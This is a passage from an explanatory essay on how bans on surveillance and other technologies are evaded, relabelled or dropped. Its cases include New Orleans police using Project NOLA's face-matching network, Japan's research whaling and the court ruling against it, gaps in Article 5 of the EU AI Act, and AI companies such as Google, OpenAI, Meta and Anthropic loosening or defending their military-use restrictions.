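Thirteen searches are too few to show how well the software works, and the rules kept the number low by excluding most crimes. One search every three weeks can hardly have much effect on a city's murder rate. If the 13 searches were typical of what the police would have done without the ban, the ban can't have done New Orleans much harm, though supporters of the software could say that one solved murder would justify it. Murders fell steeply after 2022, but they also fell steeply in Boston and San Francisco, which kept their bans.

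The council's figures also left out the police's most productive use of facial recognition during those months.

### Project NOLA

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the private nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on the property of businesses and residents, who pay a fee to take part. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022. About 200 of the cameras compare passing faces with a list of roughly 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde added others because they appeared to be involved in serious crime.

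From early 2023, the system alerted officers through a phone app when it found a possible match. Biometric Update reports at least 34 arrests after such alerts by April 2025. The police left all of them out of the quarterly reports that the 2022 ordinance required, so the council was told that facial recognition had led to no arrests while officers were using a much more powerful version of it to make them.

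The ordinance limited searches to specific cases of violent crime. According to the ACLU of Louisiana, it did not allow a third party to run live facial recognition for the police. In April 2025, police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick concluded that the alerts might be unlawful and paused them. The Washington Post was already investigating and published its findings in May. Kirkpatrick supports live facial recognition but wants the city rather than a private business to control it.

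The arrests, some of them in high-profile cases, are the best evidence in New Orleans that face matching can help the police. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the police used the network after the New Year's attack in which 14 people died, and again when ten men escaped from the city jail. But most of the live alerts told officers where to find a person already on a list, whereas detectives ran the 13 searches to find out who somebody was.

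The arrest figure also leaves out the system's failures. Lagarde told NPR that the system can produce hundreds of hits on a busy day. Nobody has published how many alerts reached officers, how many were wrong, or how often officers stopped an innocent person. The police might also have found some of the 34 without the cameras. The arrest count alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the system is worth having.

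Kirkpatrick's pause only ended the automatic alerts. Lagarde told NPR in December 2025 that Project NOLA still ran searches for state and federal agencies. It also knew whom the New Orleans police were looking for and sent the police "unsolicited" tips when it spotted one of those people on camera. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game", because following someone continuously normally requires a warrant and private surveillance could be a way to avoid that requirement.

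Two council members proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have let the police use such services openly. After several postponements, one of them withdrew it in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A plan for the city to build its own system has also stalled, partly because opponents fear that federal immigration agents would demand access to it. Meanwhile, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described Project NOLA's network in August 2026 as still growing, with camera subscriptions starting at $20 a month.

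New Orleans banned police facial recognition, then replaced the ban with fairly detailed rules. Police access to other organizations' systems weakened those rules, as it had weakened the bans in Austin and San Francisco. Reporting requirements don't help much if police decide they don't have to report searches run by others.

### The bans that remain

Most of the local bans are still in force. Portland, Oregon, has the broadest, because it voted in 2020 to also bar private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. This removes one source of matches police could get from others, which other cities' bans still allow. Amazon, which had paused its sales of face matching to police that summer, spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, according to The Markup. Banks asked for permission to give the police face matches after robberies.

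State bans have exceptions that make them easier to accept. In 2021 Vermont allowed police to use facial recognition in investigations of child sexual exploitation. Maine lets an officer investigating a serious crime request a search from the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau, and requires a record of the request. Maine officers still get searches from other agencies, but the legislature chose which ones. Several states also forbid indiscriminate live scanning by police, a narrower ban that resembles the EU's rule on live identification.

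San Francisco's ban on facial recognition remains, but the law that contains it has become weaker. According to Bultman, voters exempted police drones and surveillance cameras from the law's requirements in March 2024. In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed a bill that would make it more expensive to sue departments for breaking the law. The bill, still pending in July 2026, would leave the ban in place, but fewer people would be able to afford to sue to enforce it.

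Federal agencies could undermine the local bans more quickly. In *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, Anderson (2026) reported on a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local police the face-matching technology that immigration agents use. A ban that covers information as well as software, such as Austin's, appears to forbid officers to use it. A ban that exempts other governments' technology, such as Pittsburgh's, might not, and officers with the app would no longer need to ask someone in another town to run a search.

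### Milwaukee

Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, about four years after the wave of bans ended. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes a public hearing that drew more than 60 residents, many of them worried about how federal agents might use the technology. The department had been considering a deal with Biometrica, a data company that offered access to face-matching software in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs.

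The police leadership admitted under questioning that officers were still using facial recognition while the department worked on a policy for it. Records of its use went back only to 2024. The ACLU of Wisconsin examined 16 cases that the police had presented as successes and found that the police reports in a handful of them did not mention the software.

Less than a day later, the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, announced a directive barring all department members from using facial recognition, and dropped the attempt to buy permanent access. Norman's chief of staff, Heather Hough, said the department still believed the technology was useful but valued public trust more. The police union objected that the decision endangered residents and officers.

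The directive is a moratorium that lasts until the department finishes its policy, and the chief can presumably end it without anyone else's approval. The civilian commission that held the hearing could not have imposed the ban, because Wisconsin's legislature had removed its power to make police policy. Whether the ban continues therefore depends on the department, whose incomplete records had alarmed the commission.

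Public anger about police surveillance has also shifted to licence-plate readers in 2026, though councils may be rejecting a supplier rather than the technology. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to end the city's use of Flock's readers (PANA, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*). Fresno is replacing its Flock cameras with Axon's (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

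## How do banned uses continue under another name?

Detectives in Austin got round their city's ban by having someone in another town run the search. Those subject to a ban can relabel the conduct without outside help, because they only have to describe it differently.

Banned uses commonly continue through a restated purpose, a renamed product or a changed technical detail. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bars a call-centre manager from scoring agents' voices for irritability. The manager can say that the scores are for safety, which the Act allows. The software company can rename "emotion analytics" as "conversation quality" while the same model analyses the same calls. Or an engineer can turn the calls into text and score the words, since the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data such as a voice or a face.

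A claimed safety purpose, a new name or a technical change can each be legitimate. A system with a real safety purpose monitors the few people whose distress could endanger somebody and alerts a person who can relieve them. If it scores everyone on the floor and the scores affect bonuses, safety is not its real purpose. A new name is honest if the product has changed too, which was doubtful when a therapy app in Illinois was relabelled a self-care chatbot. A technical change is genuine if it removes the harm the ban targeted. Analysing agents' words instead of their tone of voice hardly does that if they still lose bonuses for seeming irritable.

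Technical changes can take ingenuity. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how European seed companies responded to the EU's strict rules on genetically modified crops, under which regulators had approved one application for planting in two decades. The companies exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change the genes at random, and bred from the mutants that had useful traits. Almost none of the rules applied to these crops, although producers had to withdraw some of them because of raised levels of natural toxins. Burk calls such inventions perverse because their purpose is to avoid the rule.

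The example is less clear-cut than Burk makes it. Breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before the rules existed, and the EU's directive on modified organisms explicitly exempts the older mutation techniques, so legislators knew they were leaving these out. But Burk's proposed remedy is useful. Under American patent law, someone who copies a patented invention but swaps one part for a known substitute still infringes. A regulator could likewise treat a known or trivial substitution as a breach, and let people escape a rule only by inventing something new.

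### Whaling for science

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, adopted a moratorium in 1982 that set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. However, Article VIII of the convention lets governments issue special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the convention's other rules, and the convention allows the meat to be sold.

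Japan first objected to the whaling moratorium, so the ban did not apply to Japanese ships. It withdrew the objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA, the next season. A larger programme, JARPA II, replaced it in 2005. The IWC's table *Total catches since 1986* lists the catches under each description of the hunt.

| Antarctic seasons | How Japan described the hunt | Minke whales killed per season |
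|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | Commercial, under formal objection | 1,941 |
| 1987–2005 | Research (JARPA) | 241 to 452 |
| 2005–14 | Research (JARPA II), with a target of 850 | 103 to 856 |
| 2014–15 | No hunt, after the court's judgment | 0 |
| 2015–19 | Research under a new plan, with a target of about 333 | 333 to 335 |

In all, Japan killed about 12,000 whales in the Antarctic under research permits. The moratorium still greatly reduced the catch. The first research catch was 273 whales, about a seventh of the last commercial catch, and no later research catch reached half that commercial figure. Relabelling the hunt as research allowed it to continue on a smaller scale and kept the ships, the crews and the trade in whale meat going.

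### How a court tested the purpose

Australia sued in May 2010, arguing that Japan's JARPA II research programme was commercial whaling under another name. The International Court of Justice said in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) that whether a purpose is genuine cannot depend simply on how the government issuing the permit sees it.

The court first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and accepted that it broadly did. It then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It declined to rule on whether those objectives were good science, and it did not adopt Australia's four proposed criteria for proper research, which included peer review. It also disregarded any private motives of individual officials. It held that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify a programme, but that the research objectives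 alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

The court first looked at how many whales Japan planned to kill. JARPA II aimed to take 850 minke whales a year, about twice as many as at the end of JARPA, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Yet the two programmes had much the same objectives, and Japan had launched the second before the IWC's scientists finished reviewing the first. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give the information the plan required. Experts for both sides agreed that the method for arriving at 850 minke whales was not transparent. The court found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as taking small skin samples from living ones.

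The judges then compared the plan with the catch. Over seven seasons Japan killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The minke catch was close to the target only in the first season and had fallen to 103 by 2012–13. Japan never revised its objectives or targets, and it told the court that it could get meaningful results from the smaller catch. That reply damaged its case, because if 103 whales were enough, the target of 850 was unnecessary, and if they weren't, a research team would have redesigned the study.

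The scientific output was also small. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned JARPA II's objectives. JARPA II had no end date and cooperated little with other research institutions. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programmes, defends their record in *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017), which lists aims such as improving the management of minke stocks and tracing the whales' place in the ecosystem.

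On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for review beforehand.

### What Japan did next

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. The judgment covered only JARPA II, so a similar programme in the North Pacific continued and killed 196 whales in 2014.

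On 6 October 2015, Japan excluded all disputes about research on, or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea" from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) interprets this as an attempt to prevent another lawsuit. Japan's stated reason, quoted in Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015), was that the procedures under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea were more appropriate because they involve scientific experts.

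The whaling fleet sailed again that winter with a new research plan, which aimed to kill 4,000 minke whales over twelve years, according to Global Voices' *Conservation groups claim victory as Japan leaves IWC and ends Antarctic whaling* (2019). The plan answered several of the court's criticisms by setting a time limit, covering a single species and cutting the target by about 60 percent. Annual catches were 335, 335, 333 and 334, each almost exactly a twelfth of 4,000, so nobody could again point to a gap between plan and practice.

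But Japan had caught an average of only about 200 whales a season in the four seasons before the judgment, partly because protest ships had harassed the fleet. Once hunting resumed, it killed about two thirds more than that each season. The judgment reduced the planned catch and stopped the hunt for one year, and the government learned from it what a defensible programme looked like.

Wold, in *Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling and Its Duty to Cooperate*, reports that the IWC, its Scientific Committee and two expert panels all found that Japan had supplied too little information for them to assess its new plans. A committee under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, examined the North Pacific hunt and asked what happened to the meat, a simpler question than the court's. Each sei whale yielded about 12 tonnes of meat, and Japan had not tested any of the meat that entered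 its market. The committee concluded that the trade was primarily commercial and broke the treaty's rules.

Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month. Japan's foreign ministry argues in *Whaling in Japan* that other members had ignored evidence that some species were abundant, and that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) was supposed to reconsider the zero catch limits by 1990. Japan also said, in a statement the IWC published, that it would end both research programmes that killed whales.

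Japan still studies whales in the Antarctic. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW* describes the current work there as sighting surveys, skin samples and satellite tags. The International Court of Justice had accepted that some data can only come from dead whales, so this doesn't prove that the earlier killing was useless to science. But the timing suggests that science wasn't the only reason for it. In Japan, Norway and Iceland, research whaling ended soon after commercial whaling resumed. The IWC's catch table shows that Norway reopened its commercial hunt in 1993 and made its last research catch in 1994, and Iceland did the same in 2006 and 2007.

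### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to free underground gas. The 1963 test ban covered any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", but only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies 2016), so underground blasts remained lawful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them. It also forbade those countries to build any nuclear explosive device of their own, because a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon.

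India had joined the 1963 treaty but refused to join the 1968 one. The main legal obstacle to an Indian nuclear test was a condition on foreign supplies. Canada had supplied a research reactor, called CIRUS, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives, while American officials considered a peaceful explosion "tantamount" to a weapons capability. In November 1970, American diplomats tried to settle the matter by giving India's atomic energy commission a memorandum, a copy of which is in US State Department (1972). In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) recalled that the United States had told India in this memorandum that it would not accept the Indian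 reading.

India exploded a nuclear device more than a hundred metres underground on 18 May 1974. Two hours later the foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American chargé d'affaires that it was a peaceful experiment for uses such as mining and earth moving, according to a cable in the US State Department's archives. India never went on to use a nuclear explosion for mining or earth moving, and its next nuclear explosions, in 1998, were openly weapons tests. By 2006 India had admitted that the 1974 explosion tested a weapon design, according to a paper by the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione that Dawn reported on that year.

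The label gave India a legal argument, since no treaty it had joined forbade an underground explosion, but little else. The National Security Archive notes that it "did not forestall censure", that India lost much of the foreign help its civilian nuclear programme relied on, and that within a few years Pakistan had an active weapons programme. The suppliers' response shows that relabelling can satisfy the wording of a ban without deceiving those who decide whether to sell reactors.

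### Removing the purpose from the rule

According to *Article VIII*, an American analysis available from the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, addressed relabelling by banning any nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose. The United States said it knew of no way to let a country set off a nuclear explosion without that country learning something of military value.

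China was the last country to ask for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and by March 1996 no other country supported the idea. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament (1996) that it did not agree with the concept of peaceful explosions. A compromise between the two countries moved the issue to the treaty's review clause. If a member asks, a review conference ten years after the treaty takes effect must consider allowing peaceful underground explosions. It can do so only by consensus, and a second conference must then agree by consensus on an amendment that rules out any military benefit. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, calls the chance of this remote. The ambiguity let China believe that peaceful explosions might still be allowed, while everyone else regarded them as ruled out.

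The treaty has never formally taken effect, and the politics around it are worsening. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and President Trump ordered a resumption of testing in October 2025 (VCDNP, 2026). But no country has called a nuclear explosion peaceful since 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea all described their later tests as weapons tests.

A ban that ignores purpose gives up the good uses along with the bad ones. With the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the loss was small. Soviet engineers had put out burning gas wells with nuclear blasts, but other methods exist, and by then hardly anyone still wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosions. Whaling is a harder case because some people do want to study whales. General-purpose AI models are harder still because people want to keep nearly all their uses.

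### New names for predictive policing

Renaming is the easiest form of relabelling. Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Critics object that it sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most heavily, where they record more crime and so confirm the forecast. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban it. The city's police had been early users of PredPol, the best-known product, which divided a city into small squares and marked those where crime was most likely that day. The force had stopped using it in 2017, so the ordinance mainly prevented a return, as with San Francisco's ban on facial recognition.

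PredPol, whose name was short for the banned practice of predictive policing, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and presented its software as a tool for managing patrols. It closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking had taken on its engineers and some of its business. SoundThinking was the new name of ShotSpotter, a company known for microphones that detect gunfire. It already sold a rival forecasting product, HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018 and renamed Missions, then Connect, then ResourceRouter.

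None of these names would help a police force in Santa Cruz get around the ban, because the ordinance covers forecasting software whatever the vendor calls it. The vendors probably changed them with customers and critics elsewhere in mind. The term "predictive policing" had become a liability by 2020, when the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, and few places had a ban to evade. But new names make a ban harder to enforce. A council member who searches the budget for "predictive policing" will not find a contract for "resource management", and a resident who wants to complain has to know that ResourceRouter used to be HunchLab.

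In Britain, the Ministry of Justice renamed a prediction project that was not subject to any ban. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the study, which aimed to identify people at risk of becoming killers. It used data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people from several official bodies, including the police in Manchester and London. The ministry originally called it the Homicide Prediction Project, but by the time it became public it was titled "Sharing data to improve risk assessment".

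The ministry said that the work was for research only and used records of people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said that the documents suggested the project also used data about victims and people's mental health. No British law forbids such a project, so the new title did not evade a ban. The title may even be more accurate, since probation officers have scored offenders' risk for decades. But the public learns much less from it, and people who don't know that a government is trying to predict murderers won't ask for a ban.

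Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that scores streets usually falls outside the ban because it does not assess individuals. A tool that also considers convictions can fall outside it because of the word "solely", as long as a human makes an assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

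### The technical edges of Article 5

Two other prohibitions in Article 5 depend on a technical detail that an engineer could quickly change. One is the ban on reading emotions at work. The Commission's guidelines tie it to the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which requires biometric data. The ban therefore covers software that judges a worker's mood from a face, a voice or even a typing rhythm, but not from the content of an email. A company can move outside the ban by transcribing its agents' calls and having a chatbot judge their mood from the transcripts.

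The line between text and voice exists because people choose their words and can leave out what they would rather not reveal, whereas few can control a tremor in the voice. It leaves a large gap in practice, since a general-purpose model that reads text is cheaper and easier to obtain than a specialised voice analyser. The guidelines are firmer about purpose. Under them, the exception for medical and safety reasons does not cover general monitoring of stress at work or detecting burnout and depression among staff, so an employer who merely adds the word "wellbeing" to such a project would still be in breach.

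The Act's ban on live face identification by police covers systems that capture, compare and identify faces without significant delay. It includes short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a minute. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. A search after that is classed as high-risk rather than banned. Police will generally need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime. But the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so for now the Act puts almost no limit on delayed searches.

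Burk's test would close both gaps quickly. Everyone in the trade knows that a call can be transcribed and that a video can be searched the next morning, so each is a known substitute for the banned method. But breaches of Article 5 carry heavy fines, and courts are reluctant to punish people for conduct that a law does not describe. An employer is also entitled to know beforehand whether a transcript is legal. Patent owners can tolerate a vague boundary because the usual result is a payment between two companies. A legislature that wants a ban to cover transcripts will probably have to say so in the law.

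### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary tested the distinction between live and delayed identification within weeks of the ban taking effect. On 18 March 2025 its parliament passed a law, obviously aimed at Budapest's annual Pride march, that forbids assemblies in breach of the country's rules against showing homosexuality to minors. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the law lets the police use facial recognition to identify those who attend.

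The police send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs and returns the most likely matches. The law's defence under the AI Act is that the system isn't live, because officers collect the images first and the faces are identified later. If the system were live, the law would have no defence, because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which Article 5 makes exceptions.

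Hungarian and European civil liberties groups replied that nothing in the law prevents the institute from answering within minutes, while the march is still going on. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a search would count as live if it named people who were still on the bridge, but not if it were run the next morning. The groups also argued that the delay makes little difference to the harm. The Act's recitals explain the ban partly by the fear that live identification will deter people from assembling. The prospect of a fine has much the same deterrent effect whether the police identify marchers during the march or days later.

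Other EU laws could apply even if the AI Act doesn't. The EU's rules on police data allow biometric identification only where strictly necessary, which is hard to argue for an offence as minor as a parking violation. When the postponed duties begin, the ban on untargeted searches with no link to a crime should also cover delayed identification, unless Hungary treats attendance as a crime.

The EU's response was mostly political. The Commission said that it was assessing the law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on Hungary to let the march go ahead. In May 2025, about twenty member states signed a statement of concern and urged the Commission to use its powers to defend the rule of law. The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over the face searches that year. The penalties for breaching Article 5 applied only from 2 August 2025, five weeks after the march, and the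 Act leaves national authorities, in this case Hungary's, to supervise police forces.

On 28 June 2025 well over 100,000 people marched anyway, in the largest Pride in the city's history. The following month the police announced that they would not pursue those who took part. The law failed here because there were too many people to fine, and the distinction between live and delayed identification played no part.

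### What the court's method would ask of an AI deployer

Like the whaling judges, a regulator can assess an employer's claim of a safety purpose without trying to establish the employer's motives. If the call centre says it scores agents' voices to catch people in acute distress, the regulator can accept that aim and ask whether the system makes sense for it.

The first question would be why, if distress is the concern, the software scores all 400 agents on every call, including those who handle parking permits. The next would be how the company chose the threshold for an alert, whether it can show the calculation, and whether anyone had considered a milder method, such as a button that agents can press after a bad call. Japan's case was badly weakened because nobody could find evidence that Japan had considered alternatives.

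The records of use are the next evidence to check. A company that planned to alert a counsellor should have a record of each alert and what the counsellor did about it. If the system raised 900 alerts in a year, but the counsellor saw only six people and the sales director opened the scores every Friday, the stated purpose does not explain how the system is used. An exempt use should also have some result and a set date for deciding whether to continue. The company may have other motives, such as saving money on sick leave, just as Japan was allowed to sell whale meat, provided that safety alone would justify scoring as many people as it does.

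Some deployers would pass a consistency test by writing plans that match what they do. Japan's second whaling plan matched its catch almost to the whale, and a well-advised employer can likewise write a modest plan and follow it exactly. The regulator therefore also has to ask whether the planned number was ever necessary. The test can't help where purpose is irrelevant, such as in deciding whether a transcript is biometric data or whether a forensic institute in Budapest answered quickly enough to count as live.

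Detecting a relabelled use also depends on records of what was done. The whaling convention required governments to report their permits, and the IWC published the catches, so Australia could compare the plan with the result. No one publishes how many voices an employer has scored. When the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027, companies that use permitted emotion recognition will have to keep its logs for at least six months. Until then, an employer who deletes the scores every week leaves nothing to compare with the plan.

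## Do companies keep the use restrictions they set for themselves?

Japan had to label its whaling as research because it could not change the whaling convention alone. A company that bans a use of its own product can delete the ban instead of relabelling the use. No council votes on the change, and most customers never read the page where it appears. Such a ban is easy to keep until a large customer, such as a police force or an army, wants the banned use.

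### Google's list of work it would refuse

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google said it would let the contract lapse. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

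Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The list's wording left room for more, since Google could argue that software for sorting drone footage does not have injury as its principal purpose. Still, the list had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

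In 2018 a protest by Google employees led the company to publish a list of AI uses it would not pursue. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Google removed its list of ruled-out AI applications on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it rules out no application. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, said in defence of the change that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The change came two weeks after President Trump returned to office, and after two years of competing with OpenAI for customers.

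Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said he was glad of the change because American companies should be willing to help the country's armed forces. That is a reasonable case for defence work, but Google had never promised to refuse all such work. His argument does not explain why the company also dropped its promise on surveillance.

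### OpenAI and "military and warfare"

OpenAI's usage policies used to ban "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company published a shorter version that left out "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of such harm. The Intercept reported the change two days later.

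OpenAI first said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. It then explained that it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording had left people unsure whether such work was allowed. That criticism is fair, because the old ban applied to a type of customer. On a plain reading, an army hospital could not use ChatGPT to translate a vaccine leaflet.

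Critics said that a clear rule had given way to a flexible one, and OpenAI's later deals support them. In December 2024, less than a year after the change, it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI could have fixed the problem with the hospital by adding an exception for medicine and cybersecurity instead of removing the whole phrase.

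### Meta's licence and the Chinese army

Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, so its restrictions depend on a licence. Llama 2's 2023 acceptable use policy forbade uses for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on one of Meta's early Llama models. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Meta could do little else because the researchers already had a copy of the model.

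Three days later Meta announced an exception that let American defence and security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use Llama. The ban stayed in place for everyone else. Meta argued that the United States would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. In 2025 it extended the exception to NATO and several allied countries.

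Before the exception, the ban kept Llama away from the Pentagon's law-abiding suppliers, while researchers in Beijing ignored it. Meta's defenders could reasonably say that the exception only removed a disadvantage for those suppliers. Critics of open release conclude instead that a developer who wants to keep a model from a foreign army must decide to do so before publishing it.

### Amazon's pause on police face matching

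On 10 June 2020, about two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced that police could not use Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year. It hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. IBM had left the face recognition business two days earlier, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it.

Civil liberties groups had been asking Amazon for two years to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a lower confidence setting than it recommended to police.

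Congress passed no law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause on police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature until further notice. It does not appear to have ended the pause since. Its service terms define the pause narrowly, barring police departments from using the feature in criminal investigations but allowing them to use it to find missing people. In January 2024 the trade publication FedScoop reported that the FBI had a project using Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. The pause covers only face comparison, so it would not prevent the FBI from running such searches.

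Amazon's restriction probably had little effect on policing. Few police forces were known to be using Rekognition in 2020, and forces that wanted face matching could buy it from Clearview AI and other vendors.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for them considerably. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two remaining bans prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

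In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but not the last two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans, and a model can combine it into profiles of millions of people. According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans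 or in weapons without human involvement.

If both statements were sincere, the disagreement was over who could change the limits. An "any lawful use" clause ties the limit to the law, and the Pentagon writes some of that law. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can amend it. The Pentagon could not have changed a clause in Anthropic's contract without Anthropic's agreement.

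Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

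The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a phase-out of up to six months for some. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written the four-page memorandum in which he called the company a hostile party. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

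### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes with similar wording. Challenges under the broader one go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the broader statute, and ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September.

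| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is bad intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
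| Advance notice | Anthropic should have had it | Urgency excused the delay, and a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation, contractor boycott and government-wide ban all unlawful | Designation stands |

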